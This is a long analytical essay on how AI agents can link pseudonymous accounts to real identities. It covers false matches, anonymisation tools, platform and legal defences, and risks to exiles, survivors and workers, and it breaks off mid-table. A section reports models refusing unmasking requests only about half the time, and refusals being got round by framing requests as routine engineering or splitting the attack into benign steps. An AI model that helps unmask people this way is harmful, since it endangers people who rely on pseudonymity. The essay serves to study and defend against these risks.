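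Another result in the appendix is hard to reconcile with the claim. When the researchers ranked matched and unmatched accounts by how closely each resembled its nearest candidate, the ranking separated the two groups barely better than chance. Reaching 9% recall with no false alarms would have required ranking about 450 matched accounts above all 5,000 unmatched ones, which similarity alone could hardly have done.

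### From thousands of candidates to millions

The candidate pools were also much smaller than a large platform's user base. Lermen and colleagues estimated recall for larger pools by extending a straight line fitted to their results, with pool size on a logarithmic scale.

The LinkedIn test had six data points, with pools from 10 to about 89,000 accounts. As the pool grew, recall at 90% precision fell from 90% to 55%, about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase. Extending the line gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. The Reddit line uses three points, at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates, and gives about 35% for a million. The researchers call this a coarse extrapolation that needs large margins of error.

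A pool of 100 million is more than 1,100 times the largest they tested. The six LinkedIn points are also not independent, because they all use the same 987 people and the smaller pools are samples of the full one. In the extrapolation's favour, recall did not drop suddenly in the measured results. It fell by eight points between 10,000 and 89,000 candidates, roughly as the line predicts.

Recall is much less stable at stricter thresholds. For the full LinkedIn pool at 99% precision, the paper reports recall of 45.1% in its main results and 33.0% in its analysis of pool size. At that precision the system can make only four or five mistakes, so one or two extra high-confidence errors can force the threshold up and lower recall considerably.

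Both lines also assume that every target is in the pool. In practice, a larger pool is more likely to include the target, which raises the base rate, but it also contains more people who happen to resemble them. Suppose an account's owner isn't in the pool, and the chance that a pool of 10,000 contains a convincing lookalike is one in 10,000. In a pool of a million, the chance would be about one in 100. An attacker could require more confidence before accepting a match, but would then identify fewer of the right people.

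### Wrong names and planted clues

In the last row of the table, the agent falsely links 740 accounts to people who did not write them, about 11 for every correct name. The agent picks someone who fits the description, so a wrongly named person is likely to have the right job or live in the right town, and acquaintances may believe the accusation. Wen and Li looked at cases where the right person had appeared in the search results and the agent still chose someone else. In 82% of them it named a specific wrong individual.

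A malicious person could also cause a false match on purpose. Matching systems look for agreement on unusual details, and many people's details are public. Suppose someone with a grudge against a teacher opens an account, mentions her town, her subject and her choir over a few weeks, and then posts racist abuse. A matching system would have good evidence for linking the account to her. The experiments did not include planted clues, so they don't show how often this would work. A low false-alarm rate would not protect her, because it measures only accidental matches to the wrong person.

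Because imitation is possible, people whom a system has correctly identified can also claim that somebody was impersonating them. A court can test that claim by asking the platform for login records, but an online mob may not care whether it is true.

How sure someone needs to be before acting on a name depends on how much they would lose if it were wrong and gain if it were right. If they would lose nine times as much as they would gain, acting makes sense only when the name is more than 90% likely to be right. Criminal courts are supposed to be at least that cautious. Someone who sends threats from a throwaway account loses almost nothing by threatening the wrong person. If they would lose a twentieth of what they would gain, they have reason to act on any name that is more than about 5% likely to be right. A list that is 48% correct would be far too weak for a conviction, but the person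 sending threats would have reason to threaten everyone on it.

### A study that could settle the question

Paleka and colleagues had volunteers judge the dossiers about themselves. A similar study could recruit people who are trying to stay hidden and have taken care to protect a pseudonymous account. Each volunteer would give the account and their real name to someone not involved in the attack, and the attackers would see only the account.

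With 300 such volunteers, a measured recall of 10% would put the true figure between roughly 7% and 14%. If the attackers found nobody, the true figure would almost certainly be below about 1%. The researchers could then remove the volunteers from the candidate pool and rerun the attack, as Narayanan and Shmatikov did with Netflix records, to see how often it named the wrong person. With some volunteers' consent, they could also open accounts that imitate them, to measure how easily an impostor can frame someone.

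The people with most to lose would probably not volunteer for experiments, however careful the arrangements. An organisation that already knows who they are could help test the methods on them. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) describes a test of search data prepared for the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The testers acted as intruders and used language models to group searches that seemed to come from one person. They compared the groups with public sources such as conference programmes and professional directories, then submitted possible matches to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet holds the original data, so it may be able to check guesses about people who never identified themselves.

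A platform that knows its users' legal names could score guesses in the same way and return only the totals. The accounts would then include careful and careless users in their natural proportions, and researchers could measure precision directly at the real base rate. An ethics board would have to decide whether to allow this without users' consent, since the attackers would still see the names they had guessed.

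The study would also have to be large, with the confidence threshold fixed in advance. If one account in 100 has a match, 90% precision at 10% recall requires a false-alarm rate below about one in 9,000. Showing this would take about 27,000 unmatched accounts with no false alarms. The platform would need to report results for careful users separately, such as those who always connect through Tor. If recall for that group were close to zero, the claim that no amount of care can keep an account hidden would be wrong, at least for the methods tested, even if the same attack found most other users.

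## Can users, platforms, AI companies and law defend pseudonymity?

Nobody has measured how often the new methods find careful users, but researchers have tested several precautions that such users take. A precaution that sometimes fails can still be worth taking. Against someone who investigates people for profit, a defence helps if it raises the cost of an attempt or lowers its chance of success. A few extra dollars per person could make a scheme that covers 100,000 accounts unprofitable, but would hardly deter a jealous former partner looking for one person.

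### Posting less, separating accounts and deleting

The simplest precaution is to reveal less. In the film test by Lermen and colleagues, the system rarely linked people who had mentioned only one film in both places. But it is hard to know which remarks are revealing.

In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson invited more than 250 people to a simulated social network where they could post, comment, like and follow. A language model then profiled those who consented. The profiles were often accurate, even for people who said they were protective of their data, and improved with more activity. Likes and follows let the model infer more than it could from a single post. Participants had nothing to hide on an invented network, so the study is weak evidence about people with a real secret. Still, it suggests that people who feel careful can be easy to profile. Most participants said they would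 think harder about their online behaviour in future, but they said so minutes after seeing the results.

Keeping separate accounts divides the clues to a person's identity. Suppose someone's posts contain 28 independent facts that each halve the candidate pool, enough to single out one person among 248 million. If they divide the facts evenly between two accounts, each account fits about 15,000 people. An attacker who connects the accounts can again narrow the pool to one. The accounts therefore need to cover different subjects, because a new name alone does little. Lermen and colleagues' system reconnected most of the divided Reddit histories despite the year-long gap. Someone who follows this advice strictly has to avoid the topics they know best on at least one account.

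Deleting old posts removes them from the site but not from other people's copies. Researchers have shared bulk archives of Reddit for years, and an archive made before a comment was deleted will still include it. Deletion also damages old conversations, so Hacker News generally declines to erase an account's whole history, though its moderators help individuals with privacy problems.

These steps don't control what other people post. Even if someone uses a VPN or Tor, a relative's photographs or a club's newsletter can supply the missing fact that identifies them.

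### Rewriting posts with a language model

Ordinary anonymisation tools mask names, addresses and numbers but miss clues that require background knowledge. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a comment by someone who walked over after their final exams to see the "left shark", a costumed dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl. The comment names no place, but a reader who knows the event can work out that the writer lived in Glendale, Arizona.

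One method of anonymising text uses two language models. The first tries to infer the writer's traits, such as age, location, occupation and income. The second generalises or removes the passages that revealed those traits, and the first tries again on the new text. The cycle ends when the first model can infer nothing more or after a fixed number of rounds.

After three rounds of rewriting, the attacker's accuracy at inferring personal traits fell from 66.3% to 45.3%, so it still got nearly half of them right. The method beat commercial anonymisers on both privacy and readability, and 50 people who compared the texts preferred the versions that language models had rewritten. Even small models that run on a user's own computer did better than the commercial tools, so users can anonymise a sensitive draft without sending it to a company. The tests used models of GPT-4's generation, and current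 models would probably be better at both inferring traits and removing the clues to them.

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder case, in which the attacker already knows something about the person. The researchers gave the attacker three reworded facts from a person's record and had it search for that record in a collection of cleaned-up texts, either patient descriptions from medical exam questions or real conversations with ChatGPT. They then measured how much of the original information remained in the record the attacker picked.

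| Treatment | Correct patient record found | Correct conversation found | Patient information remaining | Conversation information remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 97% | 85% | 85% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing identifiers | 79% | 82% | 74% | 74% |
| Language model edits, then paraphrases | 70% | 74% | 67% | 62% |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 54% | 65% | 47% | 54% |

The untreated texts score 85% instead of 100% partly because the attacker sometimes picked the wrong record. The Azure tool removed very little compared with that baseline. It masked direct identifiers but left patients' symptoms, social history and test results. Staab and colleagues' method did much better, but it works through a fixed list of eight traits and tends to leave other facts in.

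Every record the attacker looked for was in the collection, and the attacker's facts came from the record itself. The linking rates are therefore a better guide to what a colleague or former friend could do than to what a stranger could do, and a pseudonymous user may well have to worry about colleagues.

Xin and colleagues also tried differential privacy, which adds calibrated randomness so that the published text depends very little on any one person's record. They trained a small model with this method and had it write artificial patient descriptions. Only about 10% of the original information remained, but the texts were nearly useless. A model answering the medical exam questions got 69% right with the original descriptions, 44% with no description and 42% with the artificial ones. One artificial description contradicted itself, giving the patient good general health and no abnormalities,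 then widespread tenderness and an abdominal mass a few lines later.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that cleaning up free text can reduce the risk by an unknown amount but cannot guarantee privacy. Whether a remark identifies someone depends on the context, so no redaction rule can specify in advance which remarks will.

Staab and colleagues left writing style out of their tests. A later study by Desai and colleagues provides some evidence on it, because models became worse at naming authors after another model had reworded the texts. But rewording also removes the voice that regular readers recognise, and being recognised is much of the reason to keep a lasting pseudonym. Some communities also forbid it. In 2022, the programming site Stack Overflow banned answers written or reworded with generative AI.

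### Planting false clues

A user can also try to mislead an attacker by mixing false facts with true ones. Paleka and colleagues tried this with one volunteer in their profiling study. According to 爱范儿, they planted false but reversible details online: thanks to an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, a wrong birth year and home town on a social media profile, and slightly altered internship dates on LinkedIn.

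The agent cross-checked the details against other sources and wrote in the dossier that the target was deliberately using light obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, which was to use up about 5% more of the agent's budget, or roughly $5 on a $100 dossier. The attempt may even have backfired, since a reader of the dossier now knows the target tried to mislead people.

The test involved only one person, so it can't show how often decoys fail. The conditions also favoured the agent, which started from the volunteer's name and had years of true records to compare with a few recent changes. An attacker who has only a pseudonymous account has no such records to check it against. If a teacher in Cardiff has always posted as a nurse in Leeds, the attacker will probably search among nurses in Leeds.

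That would protect the owner, but could lead the attacker to name a real nurse in Leeds who has never heard of the account. Vague posts don't carry this risk.

### What platforms can restrict

Platforms can make it harder to collect posts in bulk, for example by requiring a login, limiting how many pages each visitor can open or refusing to sell access. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* reports that measures such as restricting access to user data and detecting automated scraping could make attacks harder, but that effective countermeasures are hard to find.

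Charging for data does little by itself to prevent large-scale deanonymisation. In 2023 Reddit announced a price of $0.24 per 1,000 requests for heavy users of its data interface, and one request can return up to 100 posts or comments. Collecting 850 items from each of 100,000 accounts would take 900,000 requests and cost $216. Profiling those accounts would cost about $59,000, at the $0.59 per account that Du and colleagues paid. To stop an attacker, the platform has to refuse them as a customer or notice what they are doing.

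Websites have difficulty detecting AI agents because a program can pretend to be a person. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) compared what websites show to ordinary browsers with what they show to AI agents that declare themselves. It tested fifteen declared identities and found that about one in five sites refused the agent. Most of these refusals disappeared when the agent claimed to be a browser. The sites relied on a name they could not verify, so the blocks mainly stop agents that identify themselves accurately.

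Platforms can also sue scrapers. In 2022 an American appeals court held that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not break federal anti-hacking law, but a lower court later found that the scraper, hiQ Labs, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Such lawsuits can deter a company with offices and investors, but they do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

Since 2025 Reddit has let users hide their posts and comments from visitors to their profile. This stops a stranger from reading ten years of someone's comments in one place. The comments remain in their original threads, so anyone who has copied the threads can reassemble the history. The feature therefore helps much more against a nosy acquaintance than against a bulk attacker, who is better countered by limits on scraping.

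Every restriction on collecting posts also affects people with good reasons to collect them. Lermen and colleagues note that the only generally effective way to protect supposedly anonymous tables of data was not to release them, and suggest that text may need similar caution. But they point out that this text makes online communities valuable. Researchers studying misinformation, suicide prevention and online abuse need it in bulk, as did those who revealed the deanonymisation risk.

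European law can both protect and weaken pseudonymity. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data, and the Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) shows how an intruder might identify people in the search data. The testers found travel to events especially useful, because someone going to a conference may search for it alongside things that reflect their home region or employer. They used language models to collect names from conference programmes and compile lists of targets, generally for one region and no more than a week at a time. Removing rare searches would hide more of these people, but those are also the searches from which a small search engine could learn most.

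### What AI companies can refuse and detect

An AI company can train its models to refuse requests to unmask someone. Yaosheng Xu of Purdue University tested how well this works with 18 requests covering six ways of harming a specific person, including smear campaigns and scam bots. Xu gave the requests to 20 models, sometimes openly and sometimes disguised as business documents or routine programming tasks. The models refused in 84% of nearly 3,000 tests (Hall, 2026, *Our Free Systems Fall Grants program*).

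When Xu asked directly, the models refused only about half of the requests to identify someone or infer private details about them, but almost all requests for other kinds of harm. Refusals fell sharply for every kind of request when he presented it as ordinary engineering work, and the weaker models then complied most of the time.

The 18 requests covered six kinds of harm, so the deanonymisation figure probably rests on about three of them, and a different three might have given a different result. Hall also concedes that some of the requests might seem banal. A 50% refusal rate offers little protection anyway, because an attacker can try another model. If four models each refused half of these requests independently, at least one would comply 94% of the time. Models tend to refuse the same requests, so the true figure is probably lower.

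Part of the problem is that deanonymisation consists of harmless-looking tasks. Office workers summarise what someone has written, recruiters search for people with a certain background, and companies check whether two records describe the same customer. The sequence is harmful because the person is hiding and has not agreed to be found, but neither fact need appear in any single step. Li identified some of the Anthropic interviewees by dividing the attack into tasks that each looked benign. Lermen and colleagues did not need to divide their attack. Their agent gave no name for 22 of the 33 scientists, but that count combines refusals with cases where the agent did not know.

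A model that refused all such steps would be much less useful, including to people under attack. Someone trying to find out who is sending them threats needs the same help as the person sending the threats. In the closing questionnaire of Paleka and colleagues' study, which volunteers answered just after reading dossiers about themselves, 42% thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people and 14% thought they should usually help. The remaining 44% presumably thought it depends or had no firm view.

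Companies can also monitor an account's requests over time, which may reveal a purpose that isn't clear from any single request. For example, an account that compares 5,000 pseudonymous profiles with a staff directory stands out more than one that asks about a single person. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how the company caught two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that used fake journalists and a fake think tank to spread political messages. This is evidence that monitoring can expose organised misuse, but neither operation was an attempt to unmask people, and a stalker with one target would be much harder to spot this way.

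Monitoring also means the company examines what its own users write, and some of them are pseudonymous too. It covers only models that run on the company's computers. An attacker who downloads a model's weights can run it privately, with its refusals trained out.

According to 爱范儿, Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a priority form of misuse, and to test models for this ability before release, as they already do for cyberattacks. Such tests would measure how much a new model adds to what attackers can already do, and outsiders could use the results to hold the company accountable, but the tests alone would not stop anybody.

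### What the law protects and what it misses

Paleka and colleagues point out courts already recognise that people are protected when information about them is scattered. The American doctrine of practical obscurity comes from a 1989 case in which journalists asked the FBI for a man's criminal record under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Supreme Court let the FBI refuse. The ruling limits what the government must release, but it does not stop a private person from compiling the same facts.

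The mosaic theory applies a similar idea to police surveillance. Anyone can see a car on a public road, but following it for a month can reveal its driver's religion, illnesses and friendships. In 2010 a federal appeals court used this reasoning to rule that tracking a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days was a search. Two years later the Supreme Court upheld the result on the narrower ground that police had physically attached the device to the car, though five justices showed sympathy for the broader argument. In 2018 the Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location records.

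A court could extend this reasoning to a profile that a model has built from years of forum posts. But American courts have generally held that people have no expectation of privacy in what they post publicly. The Fourth Amendment also restrains only the government, so it doesn't stop an employer or a blackmailer from compiling such a profile.

The European Union's highest court went further in 2014, when it ordered Google to stop showing a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debts in searches for his name. It reasoned that a search engine can interfere with someone's privacy by bringing together public facts. Unlike the American doctrines, this ruling binds a private company. But the newspaper could keep the notice online, and Google only had to remove the link from searches for the man's name. An agent trying to identify the person behind a pseudonymous account has no name to search for,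 so it searches for details such as a town, a trade and a year, and may still find the page.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, and counts someone as identifiable if others are reasonably likely to have the means to identify them. Under its preamble, this depends on the cost, the time required and the technology available. A Reddit user's posts might therefore fall outside the GDPR for most companies if identifying the user takes an investigator a month, but they probably fall within it if an AI agent can do it in four minutes for $4. Cheaper inference lets attackers identify more people, but it also brings more posts under the regulation.

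Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that profiles people from public posts in the EU needs a legal basis and usually has to tell them within a month. Stricter rules apply to sensitive traits such as health, religion and sexual orientation, though they are looser for facts that people have clearly made public themselves. People also have a right not to have a machine alone make important decisions about them, such as rejecting a loan or job application. An employer can often avoid this rule by having a manager look over the machine's report.

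Private individuals who investigate someone for purely personal reasons may be exempt from the regulation, including perhaps some of the people a pseudonymous user fears most. Laws against stalking and harassment may still apply to them, but usually after the harm has begun. The regulation also does not cover national security.

Enforcement against companies abroad is weak. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined the American company Clearview AI a total of about €90 million between 2022 and 2024 for collecting billions of face photographs from the web. Clearview has no office in the EU and argued that the EU's data protection regulation did not apply to it. The EU has since banned AI systems that build face recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately, but has no equivalent ban for text.

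The United States has no general federal privacy law, and the best-known state law, California's, largely exempts information that people have made public. A firm may therefore be free to profile Californians from their forum posts, which would need a legal basis in Europe. 爱范儿 argues that publishing personal information does not mean consenting to any use of it, and that the law should cover large-scale automated collection and analysis of public data. Such a law would need exceptions for journalists, researchers and search engines, and companies that sell dossiers would try to qualify for them.

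### Preparing for less privacy or resisting it

In *Preparing for Less Privacy*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman advises people to get ready for a world with less privacy. He accepts that working towards a more private future could be worthwhile, depending on the chance of success and the benefit. But he thinks it very unlikely to do as much good as work on the problems that the careers charity 80,000 Hours considers most pressing. He expects some people to disagree because they worry more than he does about lasting totalitarianism or the suppression of important but unpopular ideas.

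Somebody who follows this advice would write under a pseudonym only what they could bear to see under their own name. Organisations can plan in the same way. The prediction market Manifold, unlike most financial markets, chose to make every trade and trader public. Preparation doesn't depend on anybody else's cooperation, so it would still help if every law and refusal failed.

When users protect themselves by posting less, the harm is hard to see because it consists of questions they don't ask and complaints they don't make. Posting less also doesn't protect what they have already written. A law that limits how long companies keep data, or what they may do with archives, could still help someone who wrote freely for ten years.

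Campaigners against deanonymisation direct their demands at the companies and governments that would carry it out. In its *AI Snitches* petition, the American digital rights group Fight for the Future asks Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for AI agents that shield people's messages and private lives from governments, data brokers and criminals. Hall cites the policy recommendations in the 2026 internet freedom report by Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, as a sign that democracy advocates are already alarmed about the use of AI to unmask people. Hall worries that deanonymisation gives authoritarian governments a way to suppress critics.

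People have successfully resisted some identity rules and legal demands for data. A court struck down South Korea's real-name rule, and Homeland Security withdrew most of its publicly known demands for critics' data. The same tactics may work less well against attempts to infer identities from public posts, because there is often no rule or demand to challenge.

One person can watch what they write and also support a privacy law, but the two responses conflict more across a whole population. If most people stop using pseudonyms, or use them only for things they would say openly, people who still need them will have fewer others to hide among and fewer allies when a legislature next considers an identity rule.

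## Which users bear the most risk?

Easier deanonymisation does not endanger all pseudonymous users equally. A user's risk depends on whether anybody wants to find them, how easily they could be found, what would happen to them afterwards, and whether they could defend themselves. A user may be at high risk on one of these factors and low risk on another. For example, a security service may want to identify an exile who is hard to find because they never mention a town or a job. A model railway enthusiast who has posted every day for ten years would be easy to identify, but nobody has a reason to try.

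As a formula, the harm a user can expect over a year is

*a* × *f* × *h* × (1 − *d*)

where *a* is the chance that somebody tries to find them, *f* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *h* is the harm that would follow, and *d* is the share of that harm they could prevent. Cheap inference mainly raises *f*. It also raises *a*, because people who would never pay an investigator may try a search that costs pennies. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) describes a system that profiles people from social media for about $0.16 each, or under $20 for a hundred. Neither *h* nor *d* changes much.

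Better deanonymisation methods add the most risk for people who would suffer badly if identified and whose pursuers previously failed to identify them or did not try. A government that could already identify a critic nine times out of ten gains little from a better method.

### Critics of governments

During protests in January 2026, the Iranian authorities imprisoned around 50,000 people, some of whom had only criticised the government or supported the protesters on social media. The figure comes from *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest annual survey by Freedom House. *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2025) reports that the 2025 survey found arrests or imprisonment for online expression in at least 57 of 72 countries, a record. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix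 and Jahangir, 2026) reports that only 9.1% of the world's internet users live in countries that the 2026 survey rates as free. The 2026 survey covers only 38 countries, so its figures are hard to compare with the previous year's.

These numbers show that many governments want to find their critics and punish them harshly. They do not show how the police identified anybody, and many of the people arrested probably used their own names. In Tennessee, for example, police jailed a man for 37 days over a meme he had posted from his own Facebook account, which made light of the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

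Some governments are also arranging to collect users' names in advance. Vesteinsson reports that by May 2026 Iranian telecoms companies were selling access to the global internet at five times the usual price, to subscribers who agreed to government surveillance. A bill that Turkey's parliament passed in April would make the state's digital identity portal the only way to pass a social media age check, which would tie every account to a real name. Inferring a user's identity adds little risk for someone who has to register this way.

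Exiles are in a different position, because the government that wants them has no power over the platform they use but often has power over their relatives. In July 2025 Hong Kong police offered rewards for the arrest of overseas activists on a list of 19 people wanted for their part in an unofficial parliament. Earlier that year they had arrested the father of an activist living in the United States and accused him of handling her finances. Those activists campaign under their own names. An exile who has stayed pseudonymous to protect a parent at home has more to lose from being correctly identified even once.

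AI may also make some direct methods cheaper. Ball imagines a crackdown on American protesters in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI-operated personas. They build up a posting history over several months, then join the private chat groups where protesters organise. Infiltration would then be less limited by the expense and difficulty of recruiting human informants. Encryption would not protect the group, because the personas would receive the messages like any other member.

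### People hiding from someone they know

A stalker often starts with much more information than a government does. A former husband already knows the survivor's name, friends, hobbies and favourite expressions, and is looking for her new account or address. The attacker in the Netflix study needed eight of the target's film ratings, and a former husband might know dozens.

He may not need to identify an account with certainty, either. If attribute inference from one of her posts suggests which town she has moved to, she is already at risk.

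Direct methods of spying have long worked well for abusers. In 2025 TechCrunch reported that a security flaw in Catwatchful, an app that people secretly install on someone else's phone, had exposed data from about 26,000 victims' devices. Such an app needs access to the phone, so a survivor can escape it by leaving and buying a new one, but searching the web requires no access to the victim. In August 2026 Antipov reported on tools that automatically link leaked databases, accounts, addresses and location data, so someone planning mass harassment only has to type in a name.

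Finding someone's address can lead to their death. In June 2025 a gunman killed a Minnesota state legislator and her husband at their home. According to the FBI, the suspect's notebooks listed 11 people-search services, which sell home addresses. He was looking for politicians, but anyone can use the same services to look for a former partner.

Survivors have few defences other than moving again once an abuser knows where they live. Most American states offer a substitute postal address, which keeps the real one out of many public records. That does not help if a delivery company leaks its customer list or a neighbour posts a photograph of the street. There seems to be no count of survivors whom abusers have found with a language model, so the argument that these tools increase the risk is based on what they can do.

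### People whose traits put them in danger

In some places, inferring that someone is LGBTQ is enough to cause them harm. About 65 countries criminalise consensual same-sex acts. Russia banned what it calls the "international LGBT movement" as extremist in 2023, and by mid-2025 Human Rights Watch had counted about a hundred convictions under the ban. In March 2025 Hungary allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches, with fines of up to 200,000 forints, or about €500. Tens of thousands marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police later said they would not fine the participants, but a single user does not have the protection of a crowd that size.

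The person most likely to act on such a trait may be a parent or a landlord, who previously had no practical way to investigate a suspicion. A tool that gets the answer wrong could be nearly as dangerous as one that gets it right. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an essay on an internet forum, cites a 2018 study in which a neural network guessed sexual orientation from dating photographs with about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people. The comparison used equal numbers of gay and straight people.

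Most groups of men include many more straight men than gay men, so a tool that guesses sexual orientation from photographs can be wrong about most of the men it flags as gay. Suppose someone runs such a tool on photographs of 10,000 men, of whom 400 are gay, and it flags 80% of the gay men and 20% of the others. It would flag 320 gay men and 1,920 others, so six of every seven men flagged would be straight. If a police force or a violent relative believed the tool, all 2,240 would be in danger.

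### Workers, whistleblowers and their critics

An employer trying to identify a pseudonymous employee has a small pool of candidates. Suppose one of a hospital's 2,000 nurses writes about conditions there under an invented name. She mentions her ward, one of 20, which leaves 100 nurses. She also says that she works nights, as half of them do, and that she trained abroad, as one in eight of the night nurses did, which leaves about six. If she then mentions returning from maternity leave, she may be the only one who fits. The hospital's managers can check each detail against staff records and compare the style of her posts with years of her emails.

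Anonymity protected some American civil servants in 2025. More than 170 employees of the Environmental Protection Agency signed their names to a public letter criticising its leadership, and about 100 others signed anonymously. The agency then placed 139 employees on leave. The anonymous signatories were hard to identify because an unnamed signature gives an investigator no text to study. A nurse who posts under a pseudonym about her last shift is easier to identify because her description provides that text.

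Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, but an employee usually has to show that her disclosure led to the punishment. That is difficult if a manager privately used a chatbot to identify her from her posts and then found another reason to dismiss her.

People who speak to journalists face a somewhat different risk. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *AI agents unmask anonymous online accounts*, a repost of a Verge article, reports the view that whistleblowers can still contact journalists without being exposed, and that encrypted messaging apps such as Signal have so far protected users. Encryption does not help if the authorities take the journalist's phone. In January 2026 FBI agents searched a Washington Post reporter's home and seized her devices while investigating a government contractor. The risk that someone will infer a source's identity from text arises mainly after publication, when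 anyone can study the details and wording the journalist has quoted.

Online campaigns can get workers punished even when their employers weren't looking for their posts. After Charlie Kirk's murder in September 2025, activists collected the names and workplaces of people who had posted about it. By November, Reuters had found that employers or officials had dismissed, suspended, investigated or otherwise disciplined more than 600 people. Many had posted under their own names, so volunteers only had to find out where they worked. With an AI agent, a similar campaign could also identify people behind pseudonymous accounts, including those who chose a pseudonym because they feared for their jobs.

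Such lists can also reach governments. In July 2025 an American immigration official testified in court that his office had reviewed more than 5,000 names from Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it accuses of hostility to Israel. Some users may therefore face government scrutiny only because private campaigners identified them.

### Ordinary users with years of posts

Most people with old pseudonymous accounts have no enemy who would spend an evening trying to identify them, but some would still be easy to find. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives the example of someone who posts a screenshot of an email accepting their first paper at a 2025 security conference, with their name and sensitive details covered. The conference publishes a list of accepted papers with authors and universities. Another clue suggests that the person lives near a campus, and their network region points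 to a city with only one university. An agent that combines these clues can narrow the candidates to a few people.

Being linked to a pseudonymous account usually has mild consequences, such as an embarrassing conversation or a better-targeted scam. But officials sometimes ask people directly which accounts are theirs. Since 2019, American visa forms have asked applicants for the usernames they have used on listed social media platforms over the past five years, and in June 2025 the State Department told student visa applicants to make their profiles public. Until now, an applicant who left out a pseudonymous account had little reason to expect a consular officer to find it.

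As 爱范儿 points out, nobody can predict how readers will interpret an ordinary post ten years later. A hobbyist may apply for a visa, stand for the local council or leave a violent partner. Someone is then more likely to look for their old posts, which other people have already archived.

### What friends and relatives give away

A user who reveals nothing can still be exposed by people who know them. In a study by Harvard researchers and others, 465 volunteers ran a program on their phones that asked for access to photographs, calendars, contacts and location, and sent the data to a language model. The team designed the program to resemble what advertising companies could do. According to Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026), it often made accurate and invasive inferences about the volunteers and people in their social circles, though it was sometimes wrong.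 The volunteers had agreed to take part, but their friends may not have been asked.

The dossiers that Paleka and colleagues studied also exposed relatives. 爱范儿 reports that one dossier mentioned that a volunteer's father had disappeared years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know.

Photographs can identify people who live under false names. In an essay for The Washington Post, James Harkin (2026), who directs the Centre for Investigative Journalism in London, describes how a journalist searched for a member of the Red Army Faction, a German terrorist group, who had been in hiding for decades. The journalist ran her picture from a wanted notice through face-comparison tools, which repeatedly returned a woman who used another name and often appeared in photographs of Berlin's capoeira scene. German police announced her arrest in February 2024. Few people would object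 to finding a fugitive, but a stalker can use the same tools to find a survivor in a dance school's pictures.

Blurring a face may no longer protect the person in a photograph. Tech Policy Press' *AI can rebuild blurred faces so how do we protect people now* describes a test on a published photograph of two children whose faces had been blurred. Commercial "refocusing" tools produced plausible faces that may not have looked like the children but still suggested their age, gender and ethnicity. Such tools could endanger a journalist's source by recovering their likeness, or a stranger who happens to look like an invented face.

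### People wrongly named

A person can be wrongly named even if nobody was looking for them. They only need to resemble the description, as the wrong matches in the experiments usually did. In the hospital example, a manager who narrowed the search to six nurses and stopped there would have five innocent suspects, all on the same ward.

People can make this kind of mistake without AI. Hours after Kirk's murder, social media users wrongly identified the gunman as a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto. Police arrested the real suspect within two days, which settled the question. When someone is wrongly accused of writing an offensive post, the real writer may never come forward, so the suspicion can last much longer.

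A wrongly named person also has weaker defences than the real owner. The owner can delete the account, apologise or choose to reveal login records, but someone else can only deny the claim, as a guilty person would. Harkin describes a New York Times investigation that used AI techniques to argue that a British computer scientist was probably the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, which he denies. The inventor is widely believed to control a fortune in the currency, so a mistaken identification could put someone in physical danger. In January 2025, kidnappers in France cut off a finger of a cryptocurrency company's co-founder while demanding a ransom.

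### Four invented users

The differences in risk are easier to see with four invented people. One is an activist who fled an authoritarian country and criticises its government under a pseudonym. Another left a violent partner and uses a new name in a support forum. A third is a nurse who writes about staff shortages at her hospital, and the fourth is a hobbyist who has discussed model railways, his town and his job on one account for ten years.

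| User | Who might look | What direct methods already allowed | What cheap inference changes | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exiled activist | Security service at home | Spyware, informants and pressure on relatives, but seldom the platform's records | Can suggest a name without the platform's help, and lets officials check every critic abroad | Asylum and support groups abroad, but almost none for relatives at home |
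| Stalking survivor | Former partner | Spyware while they lived together, mutual friends, people-search sites, a private investigator | Lets him search for new accounts and clues to her town every week, for a few dollars and without skill | Court orders and a substitute address, or moving again |
| Nurse | Managers, angry colleagues | Questioning staff, checking work devices, suing for her name | Lets a manager compare posts with staff records privately, without a lawsuit | Whistleblower law and a union, if she learns why she was punished |
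| Hobbyist | Scammers, a forum rival, a curious employer | An investigator could probably have found him, but nobody would pay | Makes him worth including in a bulk search | Deleting posts, with copies remaining elsewhere |

The next table uses invented values to test whose risk increases the most. Harm is on a scale from 0 to 100, after subtracting what the person could prevent.

| User | Chance somebody tries, before → after | Chance they succeed, before → after | Remaining harm | Expected harm, before → after | Increase |
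|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exiled activist | 90% → 90% | 30% → 45% | 80 | 21.6 → 32.4 | 10.8 (1.5 times) |
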